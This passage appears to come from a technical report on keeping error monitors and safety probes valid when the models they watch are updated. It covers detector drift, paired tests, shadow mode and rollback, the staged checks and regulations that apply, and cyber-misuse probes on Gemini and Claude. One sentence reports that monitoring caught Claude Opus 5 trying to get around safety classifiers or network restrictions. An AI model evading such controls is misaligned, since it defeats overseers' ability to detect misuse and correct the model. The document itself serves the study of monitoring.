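| HHEM-2.1 | 76.6% | 64.4% | 52.6% |
| AlignScore-large | 72.7% | 52.8% | 50.3% |

The last column exaggerates the effect of newer models. FaithBench picked articles on which several detectors, including HHEM-2.1, disagreed. Bespoke-MiniCheck and AlignScore weren't used in the selection and still fell almost to chance, but articles on which some detectors disagree are probably hard for others too. In the RAGTruth column, which doesn't have this problem, two detectors lost 12 and 20 points, while the other three lost little or nothing.

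### Errors in mathematical reasoning

Detectors that look for the first wrong step in a mathematical solution show a larger drop. They are usually tested on ProcessBench, a set of solutions written by various language models to problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiads. The score is the harmonic mean of a detector's accuracy on flawed solutions and on flawless ones. ProcessBench dates from 2024, but papers on new detectors still report results on it, including *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* and *GPRM*, both from 2026.

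In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a newer test from 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a detector that scores each step, fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the new test. Some models that scored above 60 on ProcessBench scored below 20 on the new test. The weaker detectors failed because they accepted nearly every step.

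The 41-point drop reflects harder problems and stricter labels as well as stronger models. About 78% of the Hard2Verify solutions answer open-ended questions such as proofs, compared with 10% in ProcessBench, and Hard2Verify's annotators also rejected steps that lacked sufficient justification.

Zhou and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the model that generated the answers. They measured how often verifiers rejected wrong answers, using only problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. On the maths problems, the verifier Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The problems and the verifier were the same, so the difference comes from the answers. Stronger models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and more often carried an early mistake through a consistent argument.

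### Training on another model's outputs

Studies of hallucinations, or statements that a model makes up, suggest that different models' errors have something in common. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations. Probes trained on one model's annotated text could reliably detect hallucinations in other models' text.

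Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, designed a probe for this purpose. A second model, the observer, reads the source passages, the question and the finished answer, and the probe takes the observer's activations as input. The observer stays the same when someone updates the model that wrote the answer. One probe worked across the six models in RAGTruth, and leaving one model's answers out of training lowered AUROC on that model's answers by only about 0.02.

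The six models all come from the period of GPT-4 and Llama-2, however, so they cover only a narrow range of ages. The result suggests that a detector needn't be trained on a particular model's outputs to work on that model, but it doesn't establish that training on errors from 2023 prepares a detector for those of 2026. The probe also did much worse at its fixed threshold on the models that seldom erred. Its F1 score was between 0.74 and 0.76 over all the answers, 35% of which contained unsupported statements, but about 0.40 on the two models with error rates near 10%. A test set full of weak models' errors can therefore make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be on a strong model, even if the detector ranks answers well.

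Flaws in a test set can also make a detector's published score misleading, whether the set is old or new. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 methods on 12 models and found that four of six test collections included the correct answer in the prompt. When they controlled for such flaws, most of the established methods performed near chance.

### When the predictor has learned the test failures

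Developers can make a test set obsolete faster by using the monitor to improve the predictor. The monitor flags cases, people correct them, and developers train the next version of the predictor on the corrections. This training mainly removes the mistakes that the monitor can catch.

Suppose a predictor makes 100 failures and the monitor flags 80 of them. Training on those 80 fixes 60 and changes nothing else. The new predictor makes 40 failures, of which the monitor flags 20, so the monitor's recall has fallen from 80% to 50%. Recall on a test set of the old predictor's failures is still 80%. If training had fixed all 80, recall on the new predictor's failures would be zero. In both cases, the predictor has improved and the monitor still misses the same 20 failures.

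Rerunning the new predictor on the old inputs doesn't solve this if those inputs were among the corrected cases. The predictor may get them right because it trained on them, just as training on old calibration scenes can make them look too familiar. Its measured failure rate will then be too low, and the few remaining failures may be a poor guide to new ones.

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) used a detector to find unsupported words in a summarizer's training data, which allowed them to train summarizers that made fewer factual errors. Grading the new summarizers with the same detector would partly measure how well they had learned to satisfy it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) calls a test circular when the same family of language-model judges supplies both the training reward and the final evaluation.

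As with calibration data, a team can avoid the worst of this by setting aside a random share of all cases, flagged and unflagged, before selecting training data. The team still has to generate and label new outputs for these cases after each model update.

### The cost of new failures

The size of a new test set depends on how many failures it contains, because recall is a share of failures. If $r$ is the expected recall and $d$ is the acceptable error either way, a 95% confidence interval requires about

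$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, r(1-r)}{d^2}$$

failures. For a recall of 80%, measured to within 10 percentage points, that is $3.84 \times 0.16 / 0.01$, or about 62. The number of runs needed to find them grows as the predictor improves.

| Predictor's failure rate | Runs needed for 62 failures | Labelling time at 2.5 hours each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 620 | 1,550 hours |
| 1% | 6,200 | 15,500 hours |
| 0.1% | 62,000 | 155,000 hours |

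The last column uses the labelling rate for Hard2Verify, where 200 solutions took more than 500 hours. Olympiad proofs are unusually slow to check, and some failures, such as collisions in a simulator, can be labelled automatically. But for any predictor whose outputs need expert judgement, a tenfold drop in the failure rate means labelling about ten times as many outputs to find the same number of failures.

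With an interval of 10 points either way, a team also can't reliably detect a 10-point drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 80% to 70%, it would need about 290 failures from each version. At a 1% failure rate, that means about 29,000 runs of each.

A language model is a much cheaper labeller, but its errors matter more when failures are rare. Obeso and colleagues used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. In a test, it caught 80.6% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged names, dates and other details. If 10% of a predictor's details were false and the same rates applied, only 36% of the details labelled false would actually be false. At 1%, the share would be 5%, and a recall figure based on these labels would mostly measure how often the monitor repeats the labeller's mistakes. A person therefore has to check the details labelled false and a sample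 of the rest.

Tamber and colleagues reduce the annotation work by reusing human labels on other summaries of the same article. Their judge, FaithJudge, receives the article with nine annotated summaries, then assesses a tenth. Using o3-mini, FaithJudge reached 84.0% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, compared with 68.8% for the best method without these examples. People can therefore annotate one set of summaries per article and let the judge assess later models' summaries. But the examples show earlier models' errors, so the judge may be less reliable when a new model makes a different kind of mistake.

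### Choosing cases and creating them

A team can label fewer cases by concentrating on likely failures, such as those the monitor flagged. But to measure recall, the team also has to label some unflagged cases and weight each by how many unflagged cases it represents.

Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 runs and catches 80 of the 100 failures, so its true recall is 80%. The other 20 failures are among the 9,500 unflagged runs. The team labels all 500 flagged runs and a random 1,000 of the unflagged ones, so it checks 1,500 runs instead of 10,000. It should find about two missed failures, and it counts each as 9.5 because it sampled one in every 9.5 unflagged runs. If it finds two, the estimated recall is 81%. But there is an 11% chance that it finds none and estimates recall at 100%, and a 15% chance that it finds four or more and estimates recall at 68% or lower. Weighting largely removes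 the bias, but the estimate still depends on the few missed failures in the sample.

Sampling by a different signal, such as disagreement between several detectors, finds more missed failures for the same effort. But sampling by disagreement leaves out the failures that all the detectors miss. FaithBench cautions that its rankings don't carry over to ordinary samples, since it contains only hard cases. Weighting can correct for this only if every case had a known, nonzero chance of selection.

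Selection can also change the mix of errors and so favour one detector over another. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) sorts hallucinations on a question-answering test by apparent cause. Distracting context accounted for 35% of errors on the full test, but 57% on a subset of questions that probing had classed as known to the model. According to the paper, a detector that perturbs the prompt should do better on the subset. Ferreira and colleagues advise testing a monitor on every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because its performance can differ between threats. Such a test can ensure that rare hazards are included, but each hazard's contribution to overall recall must still be weighted by how often the current predictor fails on it.

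Teams can produce as many failures as they want by simulating them or planting errors, but these may differ from real failures. Goyal and Durrett found that the simple artificial errors in common training sets don't resemble the errors that summarizers make on XSum. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) found that probes trained on hallucinations people had edited into text transferred poorly to hallucinations a model had produced itself. Driving simulations have a similar weakness, because their drivers and sensors may not behave like real ones.

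Test builders can avoid planted errors by generating new inputs and having the current model answer them, so that the failures are the model's own. *HalluLens* (2025) generates some of its test questions afresh, so a model can't have learned them from a leaked copy. Generated questions may still differ from those that users ask.

### Measures that can be compared across versions

Even with fresh failures from both versions of a model, some scores can't be compared. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) explains the problem for AUROC. When the task is to detect a model's mistakes, the labels depend on which mistakes the model makes, so the monitor faces a different classification problem for each model. If its AUROC is 0.90 on an old model and 0.85 on a new one, the monitor may have got worse, or the new model may just no longer make the mistakes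 that were easy to detect. AUROC can be compared across models in many tests of out-of-distribution detection, where the labels don't depend on the model.

Risk-coverage curves have the same limitation. They plot the error rate among accepted cases against coverage, which here means the share of cases the system accepts, not the share of accidents prevented. A better predictor lowers the whole curve even if the monitor ranks the predictor's remaining errors worse, so a smaller area under the curve isn't evidence of a better monitor.

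The combined failure rate of a predictor and its monitor is the number of failures the monitor misses divided by the total number of inputs, including those that set off an alarm. This rate can be compared between old and new versions if both face the same inputs and the same definition of failure. Suppose an old predictor fails on 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and the monitor catches 80% of those failures, while a new predictor fails on 300 and the monitor catches 50%. The combined failure rate falls from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the system is safer even though the monitor's recall is much lower.

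A monitor that raised an alarm on every input would have a combined failure rate of zero, so the number of false alarms has to be reported with it. Zhou and colleagues use a related measure, the share of correct answers among those a verifier accepts. This measure can also be compared across generators on the same problems, but a verifier can raise it by rejecting most of the correct answers along with the wrong ones. If an alarm triggers a fallback that can cause harm, such as hard braking in traffic, the combined rate should include that harm too.

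### A paired test

The most informative way to compare two versions is to run both on the same inputs:

1. Draw a random sample of recent inputs that neither version has trained on.
2. Run the old and the new predictor on every input.
3. Run the monitor on both sets of results, with the threshold that each version would have in use.
4. Have the same people label both sets of outputs by the same written rule, without knowing which version produced which.
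5. Count the failures that got past the monitor under the old version only, under the new version only, and under both.

Suppose a test on 10,000 inputs gives these counts:

| | New version: missed failure | New version: no missed failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version: missed failure | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Old version: no missed failure | 10 | 9,930 | 9,940 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

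The new version has 20 fewer missed failures. In this paired test, only the 40 inputs on which the versions differ contribute to the uncertainty, so the standard error is about $\sqrt{30+10} = 6.3$. The 95% interval runs from 8 to 32 fewer, which is clear evidence of an improvement. With a separate sample of 10,000 inputs for each version, the standard error would be about $\sqrt{60+40} = 10$ and the interval would run from roughly 0 to 40, so the evidence would be borderline.

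Pairing can also reduce the labeling needed. If both versions give the same output on an input and the monitor responds the same way, that input can't affect the difference in the combined failure rate, whatever its label. If the outputs or alarms differ on only 800 of the 10,000 inputs, people need to label at most 1,600 outputs instead of 20,000. Those labels are enough to calculate the change in the combined failure rate, but estimating the rate itself also requires labeling a random sample of the remaining inputs. The saving is small for long outputs, because two versions rarely write identical long texts.

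The old outputs need new labels because the original annotators may have used a different standard. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) describes a procedure that takes less human work, in which a language model checks every case and people decide only the cases where the model disagrees with the dataset's label. This would miss any error that the model and the original label share, so a team using this procedure should also review some of the cases where they agree.

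The team can also use the labelled outputs to measure the monitor's recall separately on failures that both versions make and failures that only the new version makes. If the monitor catches 80% of the shared failures and 30% of the new ones, the new failures are the ones to collect for retraining. These groups will often be too small for precise recall estimates.

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so with only one run, a chance difference may look like an effect of the update. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 answers per problem to estimate how often each model succeeded. Repeated answers reduce this noise but don't add prompts, so evaluators still have to calculate the uncertainty over prompts.

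For a car or a robot, the comparison is between whole runs that start from the same situations in a simulator. Some of those situations should be ones the new version reached by itself, because otherwise the test will leave out hazards that only the new version encounters.

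## When a model update should trigger new monitor checks

At each release, a team can keep the existing monitor, reset its threshold, repair its inputs, retrain it or hold back the update. The tests that inform this choice take anywhere from a few minutes of computing to thousands of hours of labelling, so the team also has to decide which tests each update needs.

### Which earlier results still apply

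*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "assurance renewal" for determining whether an earlier safety claim still applies to a changed system. The paper surveys systems built around a world model, a learned model that predicts what will happen if a robot or car takes a given action. Several methods let such a system adapt after release, and studies show that the adaptation can work. But according to the paper, "Successful adaptation is not evidence that safety survived the update." The earlier claim rested on tests of particular components, and the update may have replaced one of them.

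They propose working out which results depended on the part that changed. The first two columns of the table list their examples, and the last shows how each one applies to a monitor.

| What changed | Result that may no longer hold | What to check in a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Calibration of the internal state | Scores and thresholds computed from features |
| Model of how the world responds | Uncertainty margins and filters that rely on predictions | Alarms based on predicted outcomes |
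| Cost function | Ranking of possible plans | Labels that say which errors are harmful |
| Sensors or software | Limits on response time | Whether an alarm still comes early enough |

Even a small update can call for new monitor checks. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of learned gains that set how stiffly a robot responds to contact. New gains can make the robot unstable even if the controller's structure stays the same. The survey recommends testing the updated policy together with its monitor, safety filter and fallback. Joint testing is useful because an unchanged safety component can lose coverage, as the emergency brake did in Terrosi and colleagues' simulated car.

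The argument for assurance renewal doesn't depend on how often updates make monitors stale, because it concerns what a team can justifiably assume before testing. It is much less clear how to automate the testing. Wang and colleagues found little direct evidence on automatic re-certification for world models that keep changing, and they treat it as an open research problem.

Some assumptions can also fail between releases, so *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes checking them while the system runs. The checks include whether the system's observations are recent, whether the model applies to the current situation and whether a backup action is feasible. If a check fails, the system can gather more information or decline to act. These checks complement a release test, which covers only the conditions the testers chose.

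*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) instead restricts the update itself. The method computes a region of parameter settings that provably meet a stated specification, such as performance on an earlier task, and moves any proposed update back into that region. This could replace some retesting, but only of the properties in the specification. A guarantee that the predictor still performs its old task well doesn't limit how many of its remaining errors the monitor misses. To limit those misses, the team would have to include the monitor's behaviour in the specification.

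### Evidence for each decision

The table sets out what a team should know before making each choice. All the measurements come from the new predictor.

| Decision | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Keep the monitor | At the current threshold, recall, false alarms and the combined failure rate are all within their limits |
| Reset the threshold | The scores still separate failures from harmless cases, and some threshold meets the limits |
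| Repair the inputs | The labels are still correct, the internal signals have moved, and a map or refitted front end restores recall |
| Retrain the monitor | The labels have changed or the remaining failures score too low, and the team has enough new failures for both training and testing |
| Hold the update | No available monitor meets the limits, or the team can't yet tell whether one does |

A fall in the monitor's recall alone is a poor reason to hold back an update, because the combined failure rate may still have improved. While the update is held back, the old predictor keeps making errors that the update would have fixed. The team should compare the two systems, each with the monitor and threshold it would actually use.

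### Checks in order of cost

The following order suits most systems, though simulation can cost more than human labelling for some:

1. List what the update changes, including training data, permitted inputs and the fallback, and compare the list with what the monitor took from the old predictor.
2. Run normal cases that neither version trained on through the new predictor and the monitor. Compare the scores and false-alarm rate with the old ones.
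3. Rerun stored cases whose labels don't depend on the predictor, or whose labels a program can recompute. Measure recall at the threshold the monitor will use.
4. If the predictor's outputs affect what happens next, run the whole system in simulation with the monitor and fallback switched on.
5. Run the new predictor silently beside the old one on live inputs.
6. Have people label a sample of the new outputs, both flagged and unflagged, as in the paired test.
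7. Release the update to a small share of vehicles or users, with a written rule for reversing it.

If an early check fails, the team can start on a remedy without running the later ones. Passing an early check is weaker evidence than failing one. For example, a monitor that reads only raw inputs will always give the same scores on the same cases, so it will pass the second check even if most of its failure labels are now wrong.

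Wang and colleagues recommend a similar sequence. A candidate update must first pass a frozen set of ordinary and stressful test scenarios, then run in a trial without full authority. If the warning signs grow during the trial, developers stop the learning, restore the earlier version, restrict where the system operates or ask a person to review it. As with any stored test set, the team has to keep the frozen scenarios out of training and keep adding new ones.

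### Silent running and rollback

In silent running, often called shadow mode, the new version of the model receives the same live inputs as the old one, but only the old one's outputs take effect. The team can measure how often the monitor would have raised an alarm on the new version and find cases where the two versions disagree. The inputs are current, and a bad output from the new version can't hurt anyone. The main drawback is the extra computing needed to run both versions.

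Like replayed logs, shadow mode can't show the consequences of acting on the new outputs. If the old forecaster makes a car hang back at a merge, nobody learns whether other drivers would have made room. With a chatbot, the user's next message likewise responds to the old model's reply. These consequences have to be tested in simulation and a small release.

If the release goes badly, the team needs to be able to restore the old predictor together with its own monitor, threshold and input processing. Restoring only the predictor would create a new mismatch. In the earlier example with 10,000 scenes, a perfect monitor for the new forecaster flags the 300 scenes where that forecaster fails. The old forecaster fails on 1,000 scenes, and only 240 of them are among those 300. If the team restored the old forecaster but kept the new monitor, recall would be 24%.

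The logs should record which versions of the model and monitor were running. Wang and colleagues recommend storing the model version and sensor configuration with each intervention, along with its reason and result. Without the version records, a team may be unable to tell whether a missed failure occurred with the old pair or the new one.

Some products keep the previous model in regular use. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 routes a very broad range of biology questions to the older Claude Opus 4.8. When a question is flagged by mistake, the user gets a weaker answer. The older model needs working safeguards for as long as it receives these questions.

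### The procedure applied to the car

Suppose the car uses the imperfect monitor from the 10,000-scene example, a failure classifier that takes raw scenes as input. It caught 90% of the old forecaster's 1,000 failures, with a 5% false-alarm rate. The new forecaster has 300 failures, and 60 of them are new.

The list of changes shows that the monitor's labels came from the old forecaster, so the labels may be wrong. The second check reveals nothing. For the third, the engineers relabel the scenes by running the new forecaster over the recorded drives, and find the recall of 73% and false-alarm rate of 11.7% calculated earlier.

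Resetting the threshold could bring the false-alarm rate back to 5%. We can calculate the effect under the earlier example's assumptions by supposing that the monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for the old forecaster's failures and one for its successes. In the last row of the table, we assume that retraining on the new labels restores the monitor's original recall and false-alarm rate.

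| System | Recall | Missed failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old forecaster, old monitor | 90% | 100 | 450 |
| New forecaster, same monitor and threshold | 73% | 81 | 1,131 |
| New forecaster, threshold reset to 5% false alarms | 48% | 157 | 485 |
| New forecaster, retrained monitor | 90% | 30 | 485 |

Resetting the threshold causes the most missed failures of any choice, even though the forecaster has improved. Many of the monitor's highest scores now belong to scenes that the update fixed, so a stricter threshold removes real alarms along with false ones. The engineers would have missed this if they had checked only that the false-alarm rate was back on target.

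With the old monitor, the updated system has 19 fewer missed failures than the old system but 681 more false alarms. If more than about one in 36 of those extra alarms led to harm as serious as a missed failure, for example because another car hit the braking car from behind, the update would make the car less safe. Retraining the monitor avoids this trade-off, so the engineers should hold the update until the new monitor is ready, unless the fallback is safe enough to justify an earlier release.

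The engineers have to test the retrained monitor on failures that weren't used to train it. If they keep 150 of the 300 failures for testing, they can measure a recall of 90% to within about 5 percentage points. They also have to run the new forecaster, monitor and fallback together in simulation.

A small release can reveal a large error in these estimates. The engineers expect the retrained monitor to miss about three failures per 1,000 scenes, compared with ten for the old system. They could decide in advance to restore the old version if they find seven or more missed failures in the first 1,000 scenes. If missed failures occur independently, this rule has about a 3% chance of reversing a release that performs as expected and about an 87% chance of reversing one that is no better than the old system. A trial of 100 scenes with no missed failures would be weak evidence of improvement,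 since the old system would produce the same result more than a third of the time.

### What developers report

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained activation probes to monitor prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash for requests for help with cyberattacks. Each probe reads a layer halfway through the model. Their findings informed the probes Google has since put into Gemini products.

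The researchers set each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted error on validation data. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. An earlier version of the rule counted false alarms 50 times as heavily. For the probe design they selected, the earlier rule gave false alarms on 0.2% of ordinary short prompts and missed 17% of short attacks, while the later rule gave false alarms on 0.7% and missed 9%. A team that resets a threshold after an update should therefore keep the same weighting of false alarms and missed attacks, or it will mistake a change in its own priorities for an effect of the new model.

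The study also shows that an update can defeat a probe by changing what users can submit. A standard attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was trained on short prompts and missed 10% of short attacks. The same probe missed 88% of attacks inside very long prompts. The selected design missed only 3% of the long ones, also without training on long prompts. If a new version accepts much longer inputs, tests on short prompts can't establish that its old probe still works.

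Rechecking such a probe needs no new labels, but it can take a lot of compute. The test data include 812 harmless long prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens each, so a new model would have to process over 700 million tokens to run them all once. Retraining can require far more, since adding long prompts to the training data raised the compute needed 22-fold.

A retrained probe also needs its own test. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. This usually helped, but for one design the chosen probe did slightly worse on the test data than the median probe. The designs seem reusable, because several also worked well on Gemma-2 9B, a smaller open model, after the researchers trained new probes for it. They do not report reusing a trained probe or its threshold on the next version of Gemini.

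Anthropic reports testing its safeguards with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, describes tests of how much cyber misuse the safeguards cover and how well they resist attempts to get around them. Unless otherwise specified, the card's evaluations test the final model and its safeguards together, as *Physical AI* recommends.

The card describes Opus 5's cyber safeguards as the same as Claude Fable 5's, except that they now allow users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, these safeguards begin with a probe that reads activations on all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. Having the same safeguards could mean that Opus 5 uses the same rules and design with a newly trained probe, or that it reuses Fable 5's probe. The card doesn't specify which,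 and the difference matters because the two models' activations may be arranged differently.

Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Opus 5 trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The system card describes this rate as comparable to that of Claude Mythos 5. These rates show how the models compare only if the monitoring catches a similar share of each model's attempts. If it caught 80% of one model's attempts and 40% of the other's, equal recorded rates would mean that the second model made attempts twice as often.

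Safeguards can change while the model stays the same. The changelog in Anthropic's (2026) system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 refers to a "prior version" of the safeguards. Such a change also calls for new checks, because the published results describe the model with its earlier safeguards. OpenAI's recalibration advice to users of its moderation model addresses the same problem for customers.

### What the rules require

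The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers plan updates in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends a plan with three parts: a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

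The agency reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application for each one. The August 2025 version, also titled *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps this structure. Some changes still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

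The plan is meant to keep the whole device safe and effective, including any monitor built into it. But none of the three parts is specifically about monitors, so a manufacturer that plans to update only the predictor should include the monitor's recall and false-alarm rate in the performance evaluation. The guidance's recommendations are not legally binding.

The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction for high-risk systems. Article 3 defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider specified and assessed in advance don't count as substantial. These rules apply to the whole AI system, which would include a monitor supplied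 as part of it, but they don't require a separate test of the monitor.

For road vehicles, UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates requires manufacturers to have a process for identifying how an updated system depends on other systems, and for assessing whether the update could affect any system the vehicle needs to operate safely. A monitor that can trigger emergency braking plausibly belongs in that assessment even if its own software hasn't changed. The regulation leaves manufacturers to work out how to measure the effect on a learned monitor.

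### Rechecking everything or only the riskiest changes

A check is worth its cost if the expected harm it prevents is larger. If $p$ is the probability that an update has made the monitor stale, $L$ is the loss from leaving a stale monitor in place and $C$ is the cost of the check, a team should run the check when

$$pL > C$$

In Duan's benchmark, quantization caused a large drop in 1.9% of tests and LoRA fine-tuning in 43%. Assuming the check reliably finds the problem and the team can fix it, checking after quantization is worthwhile at those rates only if a stale monitor would cost more than about 53 times as much as the check. After fine-tuning, the threshold is about 2.3 times.

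Nobody knows $p$ well for a new update. Shire and Kim's probes for harmful prompts kept their ranking through full model releases, while many of Duan's lost it after small adapters were added. A team that skips checks because of either study could be badly wrong about its own monitors. Duan's ranking can help a team decide what to test first, but it was less accurate on an unseen language model.

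Every monitor should get a quick check, with full checks reserved for the riskiest. Suppose a company has 40 monitors, and a quick check takes one hour of work while a full check with human labelling takes 100. Full checks on all 40 would take 4,000 hours. Quick checks on all 40, plus full checks on the 12 with the highest predicted risk and three others chosen at random, would take 1,540 hours. Over time, the random checks would show how often the risk ranking misses a stale monitor, which the company couldn't learn from the high-risk monitors alone.

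According to its Opus 5 card, Anthropic may omit costly studies, such as trials of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, for models that don't advance the capability frontier. This is reasonable for judging what a model can do, but it is a weaker reason to skip a monitor check, because a less capable model can still have different activations or make errors that are new to the monitor.

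Several kinds of update justify a full check whatever the ranking predicts:

- The new predictor has a different architecture or comes from a different base model.
- Developers trained it on cases that the monitor flagged.
- It accepts new kinds of input or can take new actions.
- The team has changed the definition of a failure or the response to an alarm.

Small drops in recall can also add up across updates. If each of five updates lowers the monitor's recall by 2 percentage points and the team tolerates a drop of 3 per update, every update passes, but recall falls from 80% to 70%. To catch this, the team should compare each new version with the last one that had a full check, and schedule the next full check even if no update triggers one.
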